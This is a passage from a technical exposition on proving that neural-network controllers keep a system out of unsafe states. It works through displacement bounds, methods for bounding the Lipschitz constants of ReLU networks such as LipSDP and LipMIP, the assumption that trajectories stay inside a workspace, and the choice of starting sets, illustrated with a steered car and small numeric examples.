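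A controller can fail the test even when the car cannot get near the wall. Suppose the controller always commands a turn of 50 radians per second, so the car moves in a circle with a radius of 6 millimetres. β is then 0.503, and the bound after seven steps is about 3.54, which exceeds the margin. The controller fails only because the displacement includes changes in heading, which are large here.

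Both results occur because the controller steers but does not set the speed. Steering can prevent a crash only by changing the direction of travel, and the displacement bound ignores direction. The test could distinguish between controllers if the network also chose the speed, because bounding its speed command would help bound how far the car could travel. For example, if the wall is half a metre away and the horizon is one second, a car whose network never commands more than 0.3 metres per second cannot reach the wall, but one whose network commands 1 metre per second might.

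The example shows that the formulas give usable numbers for a trained network with 50 affine functions, and that the resulting limits allow some changes to its weights. Santa Cruz and colleagues present it mainly as a demonstration of repair. The failure they repair starts 1 millimetre from the wall, far outside X_safe, so the certificate does not cover it.

### Metres and radians

Most of the looseness in the car's bound comes from measuring distance and angle together. The state contains two position coordinates in metres and a heading in radians, and the Euclidean norm counts a turn of one radian the same as a movement of one metre. Of the 0.0865 in β, only 0.003 is for movement, and the other 0.0835 is an allowance for turning, which does not bring the car closer to the wall during that step.

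This also makes the result depend on the units. If the engineer records the heading in degrees, 0.0835 radians becomes about 4.8 degrees, and β rises to about 4.8. The margin is still 3.25, because the nearest unsafe state has the same heading as the start. The test therefore fails at the first step, even though the car and the controller are the same.

A weighted norm lets the engineer choose how much a change in heading counts. Suppose that one radian counts as 0.1 metres, so that the length of a state vector is

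√(p_x² + p_y² + (0.1 × heading)²).

The first-step bound falls to 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.0835, or about 0.011. The margin stays at 3.25 because the weight on p_y has not changed.

The engineer must recompute the growth factor in the same norm. This is possible because *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves the relation between slopes and Lipschitz constants for any choice of norms on the inputs and outputs. For the car, the controller's contribution to L does not increase. A step of a given weighted length can now contain ten times as many radians, so the command can change by up to ten times as much, but the resulting turn counts for only a tenth as much as before. L_f increases from 1.0015 to about 1.015, because a larger difference in heading has a larger effect on the next position. In total, L is at most 1.081.

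The engineer can also ignore the heading and bound only p_y, the coordinate that determines whether the car has crossed the line. Each step changes p_y by 0.003 times the sine of the heading, which is at most 0.003 in either direction, so after T steps p_y has changed by at most 0.003T. This bound needs no growth factor and does not depend on the network.

| How the movement is measured | First-step bound | Growth factor | Bound after 7 steps | Longest certifiable horizon |
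|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm, permitted L | 0.0865 | 1.4243 | 2.22 | 8 steps |
| Euclidean norm, L from the reported weights | 0.0865 | 1.067 | 0.74 | 19 steps |
| Weighted norm, one radian counts as 0.1 metres | 0.011 | 1.081 | 0.10 | 41 steps |
| Change in p_y only | 0.003 | not needed | 0.021 | 1,083 steps |

All four rows leave out the unnecessary last term, so the first allows 8 steps instead of 7. No bound that covers every controller can improve on the last row, because a controller that turns sharply enough towards the wall crosses the line at step 1,084.

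Reducing the weight on the heading further eventually shortens the certifiable horizon. If one radian counts as only 0.01 metres, β falls to about 0.004, but L_f rises to about 1.16, and the longest certifiable horizon drops from 41 steps to 25. The best weight depends on the horizon and on how strongly the coordinates affect one another, so an engineer would have to search for it.

Bounding p_y alone works so well because the turn command does not enter the equation for p_y directly, and the car's fixed speed limits how fast p_y can change at any heading. Few systems have both properties. In a model where the controller sets the speed, the command would directly affect the distance to the wall, and the bound on p_y would again depend on the network's weights.

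## Measuring how sharply a network can respond

The formulas for β and L use the steepest slope among the controller's affine pieces. In a TLL network, an engineer can read this slope from the first layer. An ordinary deep ReLU network doesn't list its slopes in any layer, and it can have far too many on-off patterns to check one by one, so the engineer instead finds an upper bound L_u on the network's Lipschitz constant.

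The formulas also use B, the largest constant term among the pieces, but L_u makes it unnecessary. If the network outputs u(c) at some reference state c, its command at any other state x has norm at most ‖u(c)‖ + L_u‖x − c‖. This bound uses only L_u and one evaluation of the network instead of the whole list of pieces.

If L_u is too high, the guarantee covers fewer steps. The car's network has a slope of at most 6.54, which gives a certifiable horizon of 19 steps. With β unchanged, a value 63% too high would cut the horizon to 15 steps, one 213% too high to 11, and one ten times too high to 6. Measurements later in this section show that errors of 63% and 213% are realistic.

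### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so each layer can stretch a difference by at most the norm of its weight matrix. Multiplying these norms gives a bound for the whole network. This bound holds for all inputs and can be computed from the weights alone in almost no time. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the "trivial bound".

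The controller u = −5x from the one-dimensional example shows how loose it can be. A network with two ReLUs can represent this controller as

u = −5 max(x, 0) + 5 max(−x, 0).

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights −5 and 5. Only the first ReLU is on when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. In both cases u = −5x, so the true Lipschitz constant is 5. The layers have norms √2 and 5√2, and the product of these norms is 10, twice the true constant.

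In that example, the next state is x + 0.1u, trajectories start between −1 and 1, and the margin is 2. With a constant of 10, commands can reach 10, so β rises from 0.5 to 1 and L rises from 1.5 to 2. The displacement bounds become 1 after one step and 3 after two, so the test certifies one step instead of two. The product is twice the true constant because it includes the case where both ReLUs are on at once, which never happens.

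The error compounds with depth. If each of ten layers contributes a factor 40% too high, the product is 29 times too high. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, report a 30-layer network for which the product is about 3 × 10^10, while the slope at the input they examined is 0.0015. The slope at one input is only a lower bound on the constant, which could be well above 0.0015, but an upper bound of 3 × 10^10 is useless for a safety proof.

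### Bound propagation over a region

Bound propagation starts from a box of states and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each neuron's input can take. A neuron whose input is always positive has slope 1 throughout the box, and one whose input is always negative has slope 0. If the input can have either sign, the method allows any slope from 0 to 1. Combining these ranges with the weights gives a range for the slope of the whole network. FastLip (2018) works this way.

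For the two-neuron network on the box from −1 to 1, each neuron can be on or off. Each contributes a slope between −5 and 0, so the total lies between −10 and 0, and the bound is still 10. We can bound the command the same way. Each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, so u lies between −5 and 5, and β is 0.5 again. With L = 2, the displacement bounds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, so the second step is certified again.

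Splitting the box at zero removes the remaining error. On each half, one neuron is on and the other is off, so the slope is exactly −5. *Branch-and-bound* methods automate this by splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) splits on whether individual neurons are on or off, and bounds their values with linear functions, which are tighter than fixed limits. Each split can double the number of cases, but the cases are independent, so a computer can work on many at once. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe processes tens of thousands of sub-regions simultaneously on a graphics processor.

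These bounds are *local*, meaning they hold only in the chosen region, while the product of norms is *global*. A local bound is enough for the displacement proof because β concerns only X_safe and L concerns only the workspace. If the workspace is a box, the straight line between any two of its states stays inside it, so a limit on the slope also limits how much the output changes between them.

How much a local bound improves on the global one depends on the size of the region. Xu and Sivaranjani computed bounds for their 30-layer network over balls of decreasing radius. The bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and approached 0.0015 for the smallest balls. Over a large region, a local bound is often close to the global one, and they recommend global methods there because they need less computation. A workspace is usually large, so an engineer would divide it into small boxes, bound the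 slope on each, and use the highest bound.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, introduced in 2019, gives a global bound that is usually much tighter than the product of norms. It uses the fact that if a ReLU's input changes by p and its output by q, then q(p − q) ≥ 0, because the output moves in the same direction as the input and no further. LipSDP multiplies this inequality for each neuron by a non-negative number, and searches for the numbers that give the lowest bound for the whole network. This search is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimisation over matrices for which reliable solvers exist.

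A small change to the two-neuron network shows what the method can do. Changing the first −5 to 5 gives

5 max(x, 0) + 5 max(−x, 0) = 5|x|.

The true constant is 5 and the product of norms is again 10. Suppose that x changes by δ and that the outputs of the two ReLUs change by a and b. Then

25δ² − 25(a + b)² = 50a(δ − a) + 50b(−δ − b) + 25(δ − a + b)².

The ReLU inequality makes the first two terms on the right non-negative, and the third is a square, so the left side is non-negative too. Since the network's output changes by 5(a + b), that change is at most 5δ in size, which proves the exact constant. The solver has to find the two 50s.

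For the original network, −5x, LipSDP still gives 10. If x changes by 1, the inequalities permit a = 1 and b = −1, which would change the output by −10. The real changes always satisfy a − b = δ, which excludes this case, but LipSDP treats each neuron separately and so does not use this equation.

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints that describe ReLUs more accurately and a test that can confirm a bound is exact. Its programs become intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so it first replaces the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the input of interest. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one multiplier per neuron because the version of LipSDP with a full matrix of multipliers has known counterexamples.

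The main weakness of LipSDP is its cost on deep networks. In tests by Xu and Sivaranjani on networks of 30 to 70 layers, it exceeded a one-hour limit unless they cut the network into parts. Most later work tries to reduce this cost:

- *ECLipsE* (2024) replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the time grows linearly with depth. A faster version uses a formula at each layer and gives looser bounds.
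- Xu and Sivaranjani extend this approach to local bounds. In one test with 40 layers, their most accurate version gave a bound more than 10^7 times lower than LipSDP applied in parts, because the network was almost flat in the region they chose.
- EP-LipSDP rewrites the original program in a form that needs less memory and has the same best possible bound.

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on networks with 50 neurons per layer, using a laptop. EP-LipSDP handled 100 layers but ran out of memory at 5,000. ECLipsE had not finished 5,000 layers after an hour, and only methods with a formula for each layer did finish. Few controllers are nearly this deep, so an engineer can often use the methods that give tighter bounds.

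### Exact computation

LipMIP, a method from 2020, computes the constant exactly by *mixed-integer optimisation*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Constraints encode how the network calculates its output and slope, and the solver searches a bounded region of inputs for the steepest slope. The solver can discard large groups of on-off patterns without checking each one. If stopped early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

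The basic method handles networks with one output and does not use the Euclidean norm. It can instead measure a change in state by its largest entry in absolute value. For a single-output controller with three state variables, like the car's, the resulting constant is also a valid Euclidean bound, at most √3 times the smallest one.

Knowing the exact value lets us measure the error of other methods. Jordan and Dimakis did this for two sets of small networks in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. The networks in the first set had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Those in the second set had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and used synthetic data.

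| Method | Type of result | Time, digits | Error, digits | Time, synthetic | Error, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of slopes | Lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| Product of norms | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 21 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| LipMIP with fractional on-off variables | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
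| LipMIP | Exact | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |

FastLip was tighter than LipSDP on the digit networks, where the region was small, and much looser on the synthetic ones, where the region covered the whole range of inputs. The comparison puts LipSDP at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it bounds the Euclidean constant over all inputs, while the test used a different norm and a limited region. LipMIP's running time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds on the digit networks.

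If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can compute the Euclidean constant exactly in polynomial time for every network. The problem was proved NP-hard in 2018, even for networks with one hidden layer. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, Jordan and Dimakis proved that even a rough approximation is intractable for two other norms.

Many controllers have only a few inputs, so it matters how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty grows with the number of inputs as well as with depth. Under the same stronger assumption, going through the affine regions one by one is essentially the best general method. The number of regions grows roughly as n^(hd) for a network with n neurons per layer, h hidden layers and d inputs.

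A controller with three inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons has at most 20,876 regions, far fewer than the 2^50 conceivable patterns, so a computer can check them all. With six such layers, the estimate rises to 50^18, or about 10^30. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the Euclidean problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer whose output is a convex function of the input.

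For a network with one input, LipMIP also requires that no two ReLUs switch at the same state. The two-neuron network breaks this condition because both of its ReLUs switch at x = 0. The constraints allow either setting for a neuron at its switching point, so the solver can turn both on and report 10. Randomly chosen weights almost never produce such a coincidence. A tiny change to the network can also make 10 the correct answer. If the second ReLU were max(0.01 − x, 0), both would be on between 0 and 0.01, where the slope would be −10.

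### Why sampled slopes are not a proof

Software can compute the slope at any state almost instantly, but sampling slopes can't provide the upper bound on the constant that the displacement proof needs, because the largest slope in a sample is only a lower bound. In the comparison by Jordan and Dimakis, random sampling underestimated the true value by 42% on the digit networks.

The error can be much larger. Suppose a controller equals −5x except between x = 0.5 and x = 0.501, where an additional term rises with slope 100. The constant is 95. If the engineer samples a thousand random states between −1 and 1, there is about a 61% chance that all of them miss this interval and the engineer reports 5. Plots of the controller's output might not show the extra term, because it changes the command by only 0.1.

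Statistical corrections do not solve the problem, because an estimate that can be too low or too high cannot support a proof. The heuristic CLEVER extrapolates from sampled slopes, and in the same comparison its estimate was 37% too low on the digit networks and 28% too high on the synthetic ones.

For the same reason, a proof that checks a grid of states needs a Lipschitz constant from another source. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) describes such a proof for stability.

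### Bounding the closed-loop map directly

Even an exact L_u omits the sign of the feedback. Li and colleagues' verifier can keep the sign because it takes the dynamics and the network as one calculation and bounds the closed-loop map directly.

In the two-neuron example, bound propagation without splitting bounds the network's slope between −10 and 0. The slope of the next state x + 0.1u is 1 plus 0.1 times the network's slope, so it is between 0 and 1, and L is at most 1. Using only the size of the network's slope would give L = 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. With β = 0.5, the smaller L lets the test certify three steps instead of two. Splitting the region at zero gives a closed-loop slope of exactly 0.5, and the test then certifies every horizon.

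Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect in a model of spacecraft docking. A conventional linear controller steers the spacecraft, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. They bounded how strongly disturbances to the thrust affect the spacecraft's motion. This quantity differs from L but shows the same loss of information. When they summarised the network by its Lipschitz constant, the bounds ranged from 1.79 to 2.10, depending on how they computed the constant. Analysing the network and spacecraft together gave 1.15, and a method that needs less computation but keeps only part of the connection between them gave 1.23. Their analysis requires linear dynamics apart from the network and the modelled uncertainties, so it does not apply directly to the car.

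A direct calculation would also improve the car's result less, because no Euclidean growth factor for the car can be below 1. If two cars have the same heading but different positions, their positions are exactly as far apart after one step as before, whatever the controller does. With β = 0.0865, the certifiable horizon can therefore rise from 19 steps to at most 37.

Separate constants can still certify a whole family of controllers, whereas an engineer must repeat a direct calculation after changing the weights.

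### Limiting the constant during training

An engineer can also train the network to have a smaller constant. One method penalises steep slopes during training. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two networks to classify digits, one with such a penalty, and both reached at least 98% accuracy. The penalised network had lower local Lipschitz bounds and made fewer errors on deliberately altered images. A penalty only encourages small slopes, so the engineer must still compute a bound afterwards. Other methods limit the constant by adding a constraint to training, often using semidefinite programming.

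Some penalties that seem suited to lowering a network's Lipschitz constant raise it instead. Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to track the true constant while training networks on synthetic data. Penalising large weights, a common way to keep networks simple, gave a higher constant than no penalty. Training on deliberately altered inputs reduced the constant most.

Classification accuracy is a poor guide to how much limiting the Lipschitz constant would hurt a controller, which may need to respond sharply to small changes in the state. In the one-dimensional system, a limit of 1 rules out u = −5x but allows u = −x, which extends the certified horizon from 2 steps to 11. But u = −x reduces the state by only 10% per step, leaving 31% of the initial value after 11 steps, while u = −5x leaves 25% after 2.

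For an unstable system, too low a limit makes the task impossible. Suppose the next state is 1.2x + 0.1u, so the state grows by 20% per step without control. If the controller's constant is below 2, its commands can offset less than 20% of the distance between two trajectories per step, which is too little to cancel the growth. Any two trajectories with different starts then keep moving apart, so no controller within the limit can bring both to zero.

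## The workspace assumption

The proof of the displacement bound assumes that every trajectory stays in the workspace. Without a bounded region of this kind, the constants in the proof may not exist. Take a state x that is one number, with f(x) = x + 0.05, g(x) = x and the controller u(x) = x, so that

x(i+1) = x(i) + 0.05 + x(i)².

Both g and u have slope 1 everywhere, but their values are unbounded, and their product x² has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole number line. So no single growth factor L works for every state, although L = 3 is enough between −1 and 1.

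The size of the command, the size of g, and the Lipschitz constants of f and g may be unbounded over the whole space. Santa Cruz and colleagues assume that f and g are smooth, which makes all of these finite on any closed, bounded region. The network's steepest slope W is finite even over the whole space, because a ReLU network has finitely many affine pieces.

### A circular argument

An engineer uses L to bound how far trajectories move, but L is valid only if they stay inside the workspace. If this assumption is false, the test can certify an unsafe controller.

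Suppose the workspace runs from −1 to 3, the states from 2 to 3 are unsafe, and the only starting state is 0. Each step takes the state x to x − 0.4 + u. The controller u = 20 max(−1 − x, 0) is zero throughout the workspace and pushes the state hard to the right once it passes the left edge. Inside the workspace, every step therefore moves the state 0.4 to the left, so β = 0.4 and L = 1. The bound after four steps is 1.6, which is less than the margin of 2, so the test passes. But the actual trajectory is 0, −0.4, −0.8, −1.2, 2.4, which leaves the workspace at step 3 and lands in the unsafe set at step 4.

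The formula of Santa Cruz and colleagues would avoid this mistake, because it takes W over all of the network's pieces, including the steep one, and gives L = 21. The local bounds from the previous section can lead to the mistake, because they are not guaranteed to hold once a trajectory is outside their region.

### Which states each constant must cover

The first-step bound β needs to hold only for starting states, but the growth factor has to hold at every state a trajectory visits before its last step. Trajectories may leave X_safe, so a growth factor computed on X_safe is not enough.

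Santa Cruz and colleagues changed both regions between the two versions of their paper:

| Quantity | States it must cover | 2021 preprint | 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ‖x‖ in β | Starting states | Workspace | X_safe |
| Largest ‖x‖ and ‖g(x)‖ in L | All states visited before the last step | X_safe | Workspace |

The preprint's β is valid but larger than necessary, since the workspace contains X_safe. Its L can be too small, as the system at the start of this section shows. Suppose the only starting state is 0 and the workspace runs from −25 to 25. At the starting state, x and g(x) are both zero, so the preprint's formulas give β = 0.05 and L = 1. Its bound for ten steps, including the unnecessary last term, is 0.55. The trajectory actually reaches 0.16 after three steps, 0.52 after six and 21.3 after ten. If states above 10 are unsafe, the preprint's test certifies the controller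 even though the trajectory reaches an unsafe state. The assumption about the workspace is true in this example, so the error is entirely in the formula.

In the preprint's appendix, Santa Cruz and colleagues correctly take the largest values over the workspace, so the proof supports the formula they printed a year later. But the preprint's pseudo-code repeats the faulty formula, so a programmer who followed it would compute the wrong L.

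Both versions give the same growth factor for the car, so this example doesn't show the difference between them. The car's g is constant, so L_g is zero and ‖g‖ is 0.01 on any region. The remaining terms in L are L_f, which is the same at every position and heading, and W, which covers all the pieces.

The 2022 formula is sound, but on a large workspace its bound can be too large to be useful. For the system above, it gives L = 51 and a ten-step bound of about 10^14. This is a good reason to make the region as small as the trajectories allow.

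### Proving that trajectories stay inside

The displacement bound can itself prove confinement. Let r be the distance from X_safe to the nearest state outside the workspace, and suppose that D(T) is less than r. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. The starting state x(0) is in the workspace, because X_safe is.
2. The first step is at most β long, whatever L is. Since β = D(1) is less than r, x(1) is in the workspace too.
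3. Suppose that all states up to x(i) are in the workspace. Then L applies to every step so far and to the next one, so x(i+1) is at most D(i+1) from x(0). This is less than r, so x(i+1) is also in the workspace.

By induction, no trajectory leaves the workspace before the horizon. The bound on each new state uses L only at states already known to be inside, so the argument is not circular.

The last state may leave the workspace, since no later step depends on it. D(T) is therefore a valid bound as long as D(T−1) is less than r. In the example with the steep controller, r is 1, D(2) is 0.8 and D(3) is 1.2. The proof covers only the first three steps, and the failure comes at step 4.

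### Choosing the region

The engineer does not need to know the workspace in advance for this argument to work. The engineer can guess a radius r, take every state within r of X_safe as the region, and compute L there. If D(T) is less than r, the region contains all trajectories, so the bound is valid and can be compared with the margin. If D(T) is at least r, the engineer tries another radius.

The table shows this for the system that maps x to x + 0.05 + x², starting from 0, with a horizon of three steps. L is 1 + 2r on the states within r of zero.

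| Radius r | Growth factor L | D(3) | Is D(3) below r? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.218 | No |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.238 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 5 | 11 | 6.65 | No |

The smallest radius fails because the region is too small to contain the bound on movement. The largest radius also fails, because its region includes states where the system is so sensitive that the bound extends beyond the region. Among the radii that pass, the smallest gives the bound closest to the true movement of 0.163.

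After a failure, the engineer might try a radius slightly above the D(T) just computed, but this can repeat forever, with each new radius giving a bound that exceeds it. For four steps of this system, no radius satisfies D(4) < r. With r = 0.25, D(4) = 0.406 is still a valid bound, because the first three steps stay inside the radius and the last state is allowed to leave it.

Another option is to let the region grow with the trajectory, which avoids guessing. The first step is at most 0.05. L is 1.1 on the states within 0.05 of zero, so the second step is at most 0.055 and the second state is within 0.105 of zero. L is 1.21 on that larger region, so the third state is within 0.172. This bound is better than any in the table. The calculation can always continue if L is finite on every bounded region, but the bounds may become too large to be useful.

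*Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) does something similar for systems that move continuously. It splits the horizon into short intervals and computes a growth rate for each one on a closed set. The rates are exponents, so the growth factors multiply over the whole horizon. The paper bounds the distance between neighbouring trajectories, whereas the displacement bound limits how far each trajectory moves from its own starting point.

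### The same problem for differential equations

Mathematicians working on *validated integration*, the computation of guaranteed bounds on solutions of differential equations, met this circularity long ago. A differential equation gives the speed of the state at each point, so limiting how far a solution moves in a short time requires a limit on its speed wherever it goes. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) describes the usual two-stage remedy. The algorithm first finds a *rough enclosure*, also called an a priori enclosure, a set that provably contains the solution throughout the time step. It then uses bounds that hold on this set to locate the solution at the end of the step more precisely.

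The simplest way to find a rough enclosure closely resembles the guess-and-test procedure. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2025) states the classical result behind this method. If M is the highest speed anywhere in a ball of radius r around the starting point, the solution cannot reach the edge of the ball in any time shorter than r/M. If the time is also shorter than 1 divided by the Lipschitz constant on that ball, exactly one solution exists there.

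For example, let the speed be x² and the starting point 1. A radius of 0.1 gives a time limit of 0.1/1.21, or 0.083. A radius of 1 gives 0.25, and a radius of 3 gives only 0.19, because the speed in the larger ball reaches 16. As in the table above, an intermediate radius is best. The assumption can also fail completely in continuous time, as it does here, because the solution 1/(1 − t) reaches infinity at time 1.

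Better methods guess a moving enclosure instead of a fixed ball. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through the same equation for starting points z between 1 and 1.25 and a duration of 0.125. They guess that the solution stays within 0.125 of the curve z + z²t. To test this, they take any curve within this band, calculate the speed the equation gives along it, and integrate that speed to get a new curve. Every new curve lies between 0.047 below and 0.082 above z + z²t, well inside the band. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution is also in the band.

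Continuous time has no next step, so the proof cannot use induction over steps as it does in the discrete case. Qian and Platzer instead use a rule that lets one assume a solution is inside an enclosure or on its boundary when proving that it stays strictly inside. The rule is sound, although it looks circular, because a continuous path must touch the boundary before it can leave, and the proof shows that it never touches it. A discrete trajectory can jump over the boundary, as the steep controller's did between −0.8 and −1.2, so it needs the induction argument to limit the length of the jump.

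These checks are easy to get wrong in software. Qian and Platzer built a separate program that checks the proofs, and in the process found errors that made the results of two existing tools unsound.

When the test fails in validated integration, the usual response is to shorten the time step. *Rigorous $C_1$ integration of dissipative PDEs* (2026) proves that a short enough step always succeeds for a certain class of sets. For systems of the form f(x) + G(x)u, *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020) gives an explicit limit on the step and a formula for the enclosure. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) notes that in practice the test may fail even at the smallest step. In its example, the chaotic Lorenz system, the bounds blow up after 25 units of time.

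The model fixes the length of a control step, so an engineer using the displacement test can shorten the horizon but not the time step. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* works with continuous motion. It uses validated integration for the machine and a separate method to bound the network's commands. It does not need to assume a workspace, because its algorithm must find an enclosure for each interval before continuing.

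### Does the car stay in its workspace?

The edge of the car's workspace is about 2.75 from the nearest starting state. The gap is 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 in p_x and π − π/8 ≈ 2.749 in heading.

The published limits on β and L allow a bound of 3.25, which equals the margin but exceeds the workspace threshold of 2.749. A controller can therefore satisfy the limits without the bound proving that it stays in the workspace. Removing the unnecessary last term lowers the bound to 2.22, which is small enough to prove this.

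The original network passes more easily. The printed norm of its weights limits L to 1.067, and with β = 0.0865 even the longer sum gives a bound of only 0.88. The origin of the published β is uncertain, but the conclusion holds even for the largest β that the printed norms of the weights and constants allow, about 0.118, which gives a bound of about 1.2.

Of the three coordinates, only heading could realistically have left. At 3 millimetres per step, the car needs 917 steps to cover 2.75 metres.

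The check is optional for this model. The car's growth factor is valid at every state, inside or outside the workspace, for the same reasons that the two versions of the formula agree. The earlier 19-step horizon therefore holds, even though the bound passes 2.749 at step 18. If L had come from a bound that holds only inside the workspace, the proof would have covered only 18 steps.

### Gaps, walls and clipped states

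Santa Cruz and colleagues require the workspace to be connected but do not require it to be convex, so a straight line between two of its states may pass outside it. This matters if the engineer computes a Lipschitz constant from slopes, because the largest slope in the workspace can be smaller than the true constant. For example, in a U-shaped corridor whose two arms are 5 metres long and 0.1 metres apart, a function that rises by 1 for every metre along the corridor has a slope of 1 everywhere. But its values at the open ends of the arms, across the gap from each other, differ by about 10, so its Lipschitz constant is about 100. In discrete time, consecutive states can lie on opposite sides of such a gap.

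The induction argument also resolves this. It shows that each trajectory stays within D(T) of its start, and that every state within that distance is in the workspace. These states form a ball, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. A bound on the slopes in the workspace is therefore enough, whatever the shape of the workspace or X_safe.

Physical walls limit only a robot's position, but the state may also include speed or heading, so walls alone may not make the assumption true. Hitting a wall also changes the dynamics. If a robot moving at 2 metres per second bounces straight back at the same speed, its velocity changes by 4 metres per second in an instant, even if it was constant in the step before. Neither the model nor the growth factor allows for this change, and the collision may be the event that the engineer wants to rule out.

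Simulators often enforce the workspace by *clipping*, which resets any coordinate beyond its limit to the limit. If the workspace is a box, β and L remain valid because clipping never moves two states further apart and leaves starting states where they are. But the real machine does not clip its position, so the resulting guarantee applies only to the simulator unless the bound also shows that no trajectory reaches the edge. If it does, clipping never happens, and the models with and without clipping produce the same trajectories.

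Angles need more care because many programs keep a heading between −π and π by subtracting a full turn when it passes π. The car may turn by only 0.02 radians while the recorded heading jumps by more than 6, and the network may respond quite differently to the new number. The model printed in Santa Cruz and colleagues' paper does not wrap the heading this way. For a program that does, the confinement check is essential because it shows that the heading never reaches the point where it would jump.

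The simplest way to include confinement in the safety claim is to treat everything outside the workspace as unsafe, much as Sun and colleagues do for their laser-guided robot. The margin is then the smaller of the distances to the original unsafe set and to the edge of the workspace. For the car, it falls from 3.25 to 2.749, and the largest growth factor the published method would permit falls from 1.4243 to about 1.378. The original network's 1.067 is well below this limit. However, a controller can now fail the test merely because it might leave the workspace, even if nothing outside is dangerous. A larger workspace reduces this problem but can raise L, the same trade-off as in choosing the radius.

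## The set of starting states

A safety claim covers only trajectories that start in X_safe, so engineers want this set to be large. But enlarging it makes the displacement test harder to pass. Part of the difficulty comes from treating the whole set at once, which engineers can avoid by dividing the set into small cells.

### Conditions on the set

Santa Cruz and colleagues require X_safe to lie inside the workspace and to share no states with X_unsafe. The displacement test also requires a positive margin between the two sets, which can be zero even when they share no states. For example, the car's unsafe region, p_y > 3, excludes the line p_y = 3. If X_safe included starts on that line, the sets would not overlap, but the margin would be zero and every controller would fail the test.

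The test cannot certify even one step unless the margin exceeds β. The first step alone may be β long, so the displacement bound is at least β, however small the positive growth factor L is.

X_safe must also be some distance from the edge of the workspace, because the confinement proof in the previous section compares the displacement bound with that distance. The set can have any shape and can consist of several separate pieces.

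### Why a larger set shortens the guarantee

Enlarging X_safe can raise β, because the added starting states may move further in their first step. It can also shrink the margin, because those states may be closer to the unsafe set. Both happen in the one-dimensional system x(i+1) = x(i) + 0.1u with u = −5x, where states with |x| ≥ 3 are unsafe. Bounding the system and controller separately gives L = 1.5. If trajectories start between −a and a, β is 0.5a and the margin is 3 − a.

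| Starting states | β | Margin | Longest certifiable horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 2.75 | 6 steps |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 steps |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 steps |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 step |
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 1 | none |

For this system, the test simplifies to a × 1.5^T < 3, so certifying five steps requires a < 0.395. In a nonlinear system, a larger X_safe may also require a larger workspace, which can raise L.

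### Starting outside the set

Santa Cruz and colleagues take X_safe as given, together with a controller that someone has already proved safe on it. The set might describe where an operator is allowed to launch a drone, or where a robot could be according to its sensors. A set based on sensor readings changes as the robot moves, so an engineer could repeat the proof with a small set around each new position estimate. Each computation must then finish before the previous guarantee expires, and the car's published certificate lasts only 0.07 seconds.

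If the system starts outside X_safe, the original guarantee does not apply, but a small error need not be dangerous. Suppose that L is a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. One step then multiplies the distance between any two trajectories by at most L. If the true start is a distance ε from some state in X_safe, the two trajectories are at most εL^k apart after k steps. The trajectory from X_safe is within D(k) of its own start, so the real system is safe as long as

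D(k) + εL^k < d

at every step k up to the horizon. For the one-dimensional system with starts between −1 and 1 and a horizon of two steps, this gives 1.25 + 2.25ε < 2, so the start can be up to a third of a unit outside the set. L must be valid on a region that contains both trajectories.

If a sensor can misread the starting state by up to 0.1, an engineer can accept only readings between −0.9 and 0.9. The engineer can instead run the proof for starts between −1.1 and 1.1, where it still certifies two steps. Neither adjustment covers sensor errors during the run, which also change the controller's commands.

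### Splitting the set

The displacement test can be too conservative when β and the margin come from different starting states. Splitting X_safe into cells and testing each with its own β and margin reduces this problem. If every cell passes, the whole set is safe.

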